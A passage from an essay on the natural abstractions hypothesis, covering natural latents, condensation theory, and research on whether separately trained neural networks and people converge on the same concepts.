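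The mediation and redundancy conditions also allow rivals that differ only in very improbable cases. For example, a latent might equal the coin's bias unless a one-in-a-million event occurs, and be reversed if it does. Since h(0.000001) is about 0.00002 bits, the change adds at most that much to each redundancy error and at most about twice as much to the mediation error. If Alice sees only a one-in-a-million chance of meeting an object first observed after T, then "green" and "grue" differ just as little for her.

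Making late objects common doesn't solve the problem. Suppose miners discover a new mineral, and the two parts of the world are the colours of two samples, one mined before T and one after. Ann is certain that the samples will be both green or both blue, so "green or blue" is a natural latent relative to her probabilities. Ben is certain that they will be both grue or both bleen, so "grue or bleen" is a natural latent relative to his. The theorem doesn't apply to Ann and Ben, because they make different predictions, and it gives us no reason to prefer hers. Anyone who thinks she is more reasonable needs an argument about evidence, like the one in Williams's derivation.

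### Choosing the parts

The errors also depend on how we divide the world. If we treat each of the 200 coin flips as a separate part, the bias is no longer close to natural, because a single flip leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about it. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks.

A stranger division reverses the earlier result. Suppose we leave the first batch as it is, but swap heads and tails throughout the second batch if flip 17 of the first is heads. We can undo this swap, so no information is lost. But when the swap happens, the second batch looks like 100 flips of a coin with the reversed bias.

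| | Mediation error, original parts | Left open by second part, original | Mediation error, rewritten parts | Left open by second part, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 bits | 0.00006 bits | about 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
| Reversed bias | about 1 bit | about 0.88 bits | 0 bits | under 0.0001 bits |

The bias and the reversed bias have changed places, as green and grue did when we counted connectives in a language with "grue" and "bleen" as primitives. So choosing the parts brings back the problem of the privileged language.

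In a slide presentation, Wentworth says that we can pick chunks of the world so that their summaries are compact. Compactness doesn't help here, because the reversed bias is as compact as the bias. Wentworth has also given a better answer, which is that physics already divides the world into parts. Things mostly affect what is near them, so a sensible part is a region of space and time. Someone in the room where the second batch took place sees the original flips, and can't produce the rewritten version without knowing the result of flip 17.

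Locality excludes the rewritten batch, but it may also exclude descriptions that scientists find useful. For example, two particles might always be on the same side of a wall, sometimes the left and sometimes the right. If the parts are the two positions, we can infer the side from either one. But physicists often describe such a pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. We can infer the side from the midpoint but perhaps not from the distance, so the side is no longer redundant. Other concepts, such as number, don't fit a division into places, because we can't tell that there are three things on the floor by looking at any one of them.

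A participant in the discussion of *Natural latents* raises a more general worry about circularity, that we have to use some of our own concepts before we can describe the world at all. Even so, locality requires less than Lewis's privileged language, because we only need to know what is near what, without a list of all the perfectly natural properties.

### Comparison with Lewis

| | Lewis | Wentworth and Lorell |
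|---|---|---|
| What is natural | Properties | Variables |
| Relative to what | Nothing | A probability distribution and a division into parts |
| How to measure it | Length of definition in physical terms | Errors in mediation and redundancy |
| What it is for | Helping to make an interpretation correct | Guaranteeing translation between models |

Lewis's naturalness is absolute, so a property that is natural for one thinker is natural for every other. But something can start or stop being a natural abstraction as the world changes. Wentworth notes that if the Earth were destroyed except for a single tree, much of that tree's DNA would no longer provide information about anything far away, so it would stop being a natural abstraction. The sequence shared by a forest of related trees can be a natural abstraction.

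This relativity helps with artefacts. We can learn a good deal about a right shoe from the left one without defining shoes in terms of particles. The model and size of the pair are close to a natural latent, since we can read them off either shoe, and once we know them, we can learn little more about the right shoe from the left.

The same relativity makes wolves and snow hard to separate. If they always appear together in the classifier's photographs, "wolf" and "snow" are the same variable relative to those photographs. They differ only relative to a wider distribution that includes wolves in summer and snow without wolves. Lewis's measure, by contrast, ranks one above the other, though not always correctly.

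We could use natural latents as a measure of eligibility, and prefer interpretations that assign them. For Karl, this risks being circular, because his degrees of belief are among the things we want to find out, so we can't assume them when we measure which contents are natural for him. A network's training data gives us a distribution that doesn't depend on how we interpret the network. The measure is therefore more practical for networks than for people, although it still can't separate wolves from snow if the two always appear together in the data.

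### Condensation

A single natural latent captures what several parts have in common, but we usually need many concepts, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with systems of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose tags include any of those questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes the information together, so we can't answer a typical question by retrieving only a small part of it.

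*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. There are 4 bits of information, 1 for the topic and 1 for each word's choice. We can store each word separately, at 2 bits each, or store the topic once and tag it with the words it concerns. The table shows how many bits we have to read to answer a question.

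| Question | Information needed | Words stored separately | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the system that tags the topic with all three words never makes us read more than we need. Eisenstat calls such a system a perfect condensation. Given two perfect condensations of the same observations, we can choose any set of those observations and collect, from each system, the concepts tagged with all of them, including concepts that also have other tags. Eisenstat proves that each collection, taken as a whole, is a function of the other. An approximate version of the theorem covers systems that are nearly perfect.

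The topic is also a natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) proves that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. It also proves that a condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observations, which we can recover from all but one of the observations in the group. We get the ordinary kind if the group contains no smaller clusters with information of their own. The paper also shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

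Condensation separates broad concepts from narrow ones, but it doesn't solve the problem of the gear. Concepts with the same tags count as one variable, so if every patch reveals both speed and temperature, the theory gives us no way to split them. We also have to choose the observations first, and Demski points out that dividing them into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, and some sets of observations have no near-perfect condensation.

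In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks how much agreement we can expect in less tidy cases. If the concepts in each system apply to sufficiently different sets of observations, the two systems' concepts should match one to one. Otherwise, it may take a few concepts in one system to determine a single concept in the other. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by chance at each step. One agent might summarise the walk by its value at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, while another uses different cut points. Each can approximately work out the other's summaries, but their concepts don't match one to one. The same may be true of ordinary objects, since we can't get a good idea of a tree's shape without learning something about its branches. This counts against Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are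 clearly separate, at least for things with structure at every scale.

Kirchner tried the theory on features from small language models. For each set of features, Kirchner calculated how many bits it would save compared with storing every word separately. In artificial data with seven known concepts, a sparse autoencoder's features achieved 86% of the possible saving. They also did better than two simpler methods on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, did better than the sparse autoencoder in a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. The sparse autoencoder had used up its features on single words, such as "gym" and "pen".

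The results depended on treating each position in the text as a separate observation. With random passages from the web, none of the methods saved a meaningful amount, perhaps because related words don't keep to fixed positions. Kirchner also hasn't tested Eisenstat's main prediction, but suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points to see whether their best concepts agree.

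## Do different networks, and people, arrive at the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which we can translate one learner's concept into another's, but only experiments can show whether separately trained networks learn such concepts. In experiments so far, networks have shown considerable agreement on broad categories and much less on details. Even where their concepts match, the cause could be the world or something else the networks have in common.

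### Photographs and captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. By analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

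Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items produce similar activations in each. They couldn't compare them unit by unit, because the twelfth unit in one network doesn't correspond to the twelfth unit in another. They gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each photograph, they found the ten others with the most similar activations, and they did the same for its caption. If three of the ten neighbouring captions belong to neighbouring photographs, the pair scores 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all pairs.

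Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Similarly, among 78 vision models, those that succeeded at more tasks were more like one another. However, the score between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1. This is well above the score of about 0.01 that two unrelated networks would get on a collection of 1,024 items, but most of the neighbours were still different. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

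They suggested several reasons to expect convergence. A network that must perform many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its input, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that the diversity of tasks matters most.

### How much agreement is left?

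Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some similarity measures rise with the number of units even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each offer 2,304.

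To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the photographs many times and counted only the similarity above what shuffled captions typically produce. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly a language model's ability correlated with its agreement with vision models.

| Measure of agreement | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
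|---|---|---|
| Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The models became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that agreement isn't only local. They connected all the items in a single tree with the smallest total link length. More capable models agreed more about which links belonged to this tree, which spans the whole collection. Agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) pointed out that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those that the vision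 and language models shared, so the tree result mostly repeats the earlier one about neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can remove a trend because of how it handles the best match among many layers. When they compared models at a fixed layer, overall similarity still tended to change with model size in the same direction as before the correction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on more than neighbourhoods.

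The measured agreement between models also depends on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the nearest-neighbour score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. For a photograph of a car, a small collection has few other cars to match it with, so both models choose the same ones. In a large collection, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

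The drop is partly due to a stricter test, since an item's ten nearest neighbors out of 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest out of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead, the score stayed stable. But the stricter test can't explain the whole drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Vision and language models seem to both group cars together but differ in which cars they place closest to each other.

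Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions limited the agreement between language and vision models by leaving out details in the images. Longer captions improved agreement up to a length of 100 to 250 words, but the gains stopped well short of the agreement between two vision models. The researchers also tested 55 language models. When they measured ability by reasoning tests, recent models no longer followed the original trend of agreement increasing with ability. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well the models predict text. These results count against the prediction that agreement will keep increasing as models become more capable.

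### Translating without a dictionary

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models usually produce completely different lists for the same text. If we had both models' lists for each of a few thousand texts, we could use them to learn to translate between the models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate without any such paired lists.

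They trained a translator on a million embeddings from each model, all of different texts. It converts an embedding from either model into a common format and then into the other model's format. Training pushes it towards translations with these properties:

1. A second network can't tell them apart from the other model's genuine embeddings.
2. Translating an embedding there and back returns the original.
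3. Texts that were similar before translation are still similar afterwards.

The first property alone isn't enough, because a translator could turn every text about football into a convincing embedding of a text about cooking. The third property makes this mix-up harder, since the similarities among the football texts would have to match those among the cooking texts. In one test, the full method identified the right embedding among 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. Without the requirement to preserve similarities, accuracy fell to about zero.

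The next table shows the results for models with different underlying networks. The last row is for CLIP, which was trained on both images and text.

| What the translator had to match | How often it chose the right embedding |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP | 0–72% |

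The successes are impressive because copying the embeddings without translation almost never worked for these pairs of models. But these results were the best of several training runs, and the method was much less reliable on specialised texts. Three of the other models were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. They probably inherited this agreement from BERT, rather than each having learned it separately from the data.

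Translation also works on whole texts rather than separate concepts. Even if we can translate "the wolf crossed the snow" between two models, we still don't know whether either model has a separate feature for wolves.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Sparse autoencoders list features one by one, but the list depends on the random weights they start with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activations from a small language model, in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity.

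An autoencoder uses one direction to detect a feature and another to rebuild the activations from it. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if each of its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's corresponding direction, where 1 means the two directions are the same. Only 42% of features met this standard. For a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

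The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the language model GPT-2 Small. When they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure", captured information the smaller one had missed. Others largely duplicated or combined what was already there.

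In their example of a combination, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features.

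Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 by training another autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary. The new autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of such parts picked out the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the original features, so they are not a complete list of simpler concepts either.

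This shows that we can't find a network's one true list of concepts just by looking for a few features that reconstruct its activations. It doesn't show that different networks have different concepts, because the disagreement arises within a single network.

Other researchers think the disagreement is less serious. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a consistency of 0.80 between training runs with a suitable type of autoencoder. This is an average similarity, so we can't compare it directly with Paulo and Belrose's percentages. If 60% of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% of features would count as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) studies the effect of constraining an autoencoder's weights and reports both kinds of score.

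The features that change between runs may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions depend mostly on the stable features. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of how words are written. In artificial data with known features, different runs found the same small region of activation space but divided it along different directions. This is like one person recording a gear's speed and temperature while another records their product and ratio.

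Another way to increase agreement is to restrict the dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of activations that the network produces. But according to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the resulting stability is an artefact of how researchers start and measure the training runs. With the usual settings, every run starts with the same dictionary, so we should expect the final dictionaries to be similar.

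### Comparing networks with people

Colour is a convenient test because psychologists have mapped which colours people find similar. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people do. They also obtained roughly the same arrangement from images by counting how often colours occur near each other.

The result from images is better evidence that the world leads different learners to the same arrangement, because language models learn from text that people wrote and could have picked up human colour concepts from it. The images aren't entirely independent of people either, since people choose what to photograph. And two learners can arrange colours the same way but draw the boundaries between them in different places, as English and French speakers might do with "green" and "vert".

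People may also need different concepts from those that suit a network. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how people and language models trade off compression against meaning. If you hear that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground, you may remember only "big scary dog near kids", which drops the breed and colour but keeps what a parent would care about. A network that has to predict the next word might do better by keeping "Labrador". The study's measures of compression and similarity don't capture all of human abstraction, so people and models could match closely on them and still differ in ways like this.

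*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction about brains from Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. If brains and networks both approach the same model of reality, larger and more capable models should resemble brain activity more closely. But this could happen for other reasons. Huh and colleagues note that engineers train vision networks on tasks that evolution also shaped human vision to perform, such as recognising objects. They add that many AI researchers aim for human-like systems, so the networks we have may be more like us than networks in general would be.

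### Shared causes of agreement

Suppose two classifiers learn from photographs in which wolves always appear in snow. Both might learn to detect snow and label it "wolf". They would agree perfectly, but only because their photographs had the same accidental pattern. Koepke and colleagues likewise think we should expect vision and language models to agree on broad categories because they learn from overlapping internet data.

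Architecture can produce agreement even without data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using the same overall similarity measure whose trend largely disappeared in Gröger and colleagues' study. Models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. The paper concludes that the agreement left after training comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics. That conclusion is too strong, because training could replace one source of agreement with another. Two people who have never studied birds may agree that all small brown birds are alike, and after studying them may agree about fewer cases but for better reasons. Still, we can infer little from a high score about what networks have learned unless we know how untrained networks score.

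The training objective matters too. Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for convergence that relies on learners which represent how often things occur together. For two things a and b, such a learner's measure of similarity approaches

log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

apart from a constant. If a and b each occur in 10% of scenes and occur together in 4%, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, so the value is log₂ 4 = 2. In an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one description, images and descriptions occur together equally often. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities.

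The argument shows how learners could agree without copying one another, but it assumes matching data and the same kind of objective. It also doesn't apply if a caption leaves out part of the scene. Huh and colleagues accept this limitation and give the example of using a picture to convey a belief in freedom of speech. Shi and colleagues proved for a simple model that two learners with different objectives of this kind can rank all the distances in the same order but disagree on their values. Some of their related predictions failed when they tested trained networks, so it isn't clear how far this result extends.

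A supporter of the natural abstractions hypothesis can reply that shared data isn't a rival explanation, because the data came from the world and the world's structure is what makes learners agree. This is a good reply if networks would learn the same concepts from other samples of the world. If one classifier were trained on photographs from the Arctic and another on photographs from a summer forest, both would probably still have a use for "wolf", but they would no longer share a concept of snow.

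### Which colour is which?

In the tests with photographs and captions, researchers already knew which caption belonged to which photograph, but Jha and colleagues' translator had to infer the matching from the structure of the embeddings. To see when this is possible, suppose a network places five colours at the following distances from one another.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Pink | Turquoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
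| Red | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Blue | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Pink | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Turquoise | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0 |

If we know the distances between colors but not their names, and we have only red, green and blue, we can assign the names in six ways, since all three are equally far apart. Adding pink reduces this to two, because red must be the color close to pink, but we can still swap green and blue. Adding turquoise leaves only the correct assignment, since turquoise is slightly closer to green than to blue.

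In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) prove that similarities alone cannot distinguish the correct matching from another that preserves every distance. Their main example is nine hues spaced evenly around a colour wheel. Rotating the wheel by one step renames every hue but changes no distances. Searching 64 times as hard for the right matching didn't help, whereas the same method always succeeded with nine irregularly placed points. People's judgements of the nine hues also allowed a correct matching, because people don't find the hues evenly spaced.

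Xu and Kanan then used 93 sets of activations from vision models. They split the units in each set into two halves and tried to match the colours across the halves from similarities alone. Of the matchings, 75% were badly wrong for the evenly spaced hues, compared with 2% for nine colours chosen to avoid such symmetries. Ordinary things are less regular than a colour wheel, and a set of 200 everyday objects, arranged by how similar people find them, showed no sign of this problem. This helps explain how Jha and colleagues could translate texts without any pairs.

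We can use irregularity in the similarities among patterns to match one network's patterns to another's, but not to determine what the patterns stand for. For that, we also need to know what produces them and how the networks use them. Agreement between networks doesn't settle whether a pattern stands for green or grue, because we can change the label from one to the other in both networks without changing any of the similarities.

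*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses what philosophers call the disjunction problem to make a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If a state appears for horses and sometimes for cows on a dark night, it could represent "horse" and occasionally be wrong, or it could represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Measures of how states vary together can't distinguish these two interpretations. The paper suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

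Training more autoencoders wouldn't settle what a feature represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no method that only reconstructs those activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If wolves always appeared with snow, a hundred autoencoders could all learn the same feature, and we still wouldn't know whether it represents wolves or snow.

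### What would support the hypothesis?

According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have no consensus on what networks are converging towards. The natural abstractions hypothesis suggests that networks should agree on whatever we can recover from many separate parts of the world. Some of the disagreement above is therefore less of a problem for the hypothesis. For example, a short caption rarely mentions a car's pose, so we can't recover the pose from both the photograph and the caption, and the hypothesis gives us no reason to expect agreement about it. Longer captions also fail to close the gap, which is a bigger problem for the hypothesis if those captions contain the missing details.

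The best support for the hypothesis would come from capable networks that had separate training data, different architectures and different objectives, but whose concepts we could still translate into one another. They would have to agree more than untrained networks do, and about more than broad categories. It would count against the hypothesis if the agreement disappeared when networks shared neither data nor a common ancestor such as BERT.

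Finding a strange extra concept in a network would not refute it. An image classifier may use textures that people can't see and still have features from which we can recover "wolf". A more serious counterexample would be a network that had plenty of varied data about wolves and predicted their behaviour well, but whose activations gave no practical way to recover the concept. The Othello networks that often confused different boards with the same legal moves are a possible case, although they kept some information about the board beyond its legal moves.

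Sparse autoencoders could provide a more specific test. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tend to appear in every dictionary. This could be because an autoencoder trains on more examples of common features. We could therefore compare features that are active equally often, and measure how well we can recover each one from separate parts of a text. The hypothesis would gain support if the more recoverable features appeared in more dictionaries, especially if they also appeared in different language models. If only frequency mattered, the features that dictionaries share would be no evidence for natural abstractions.
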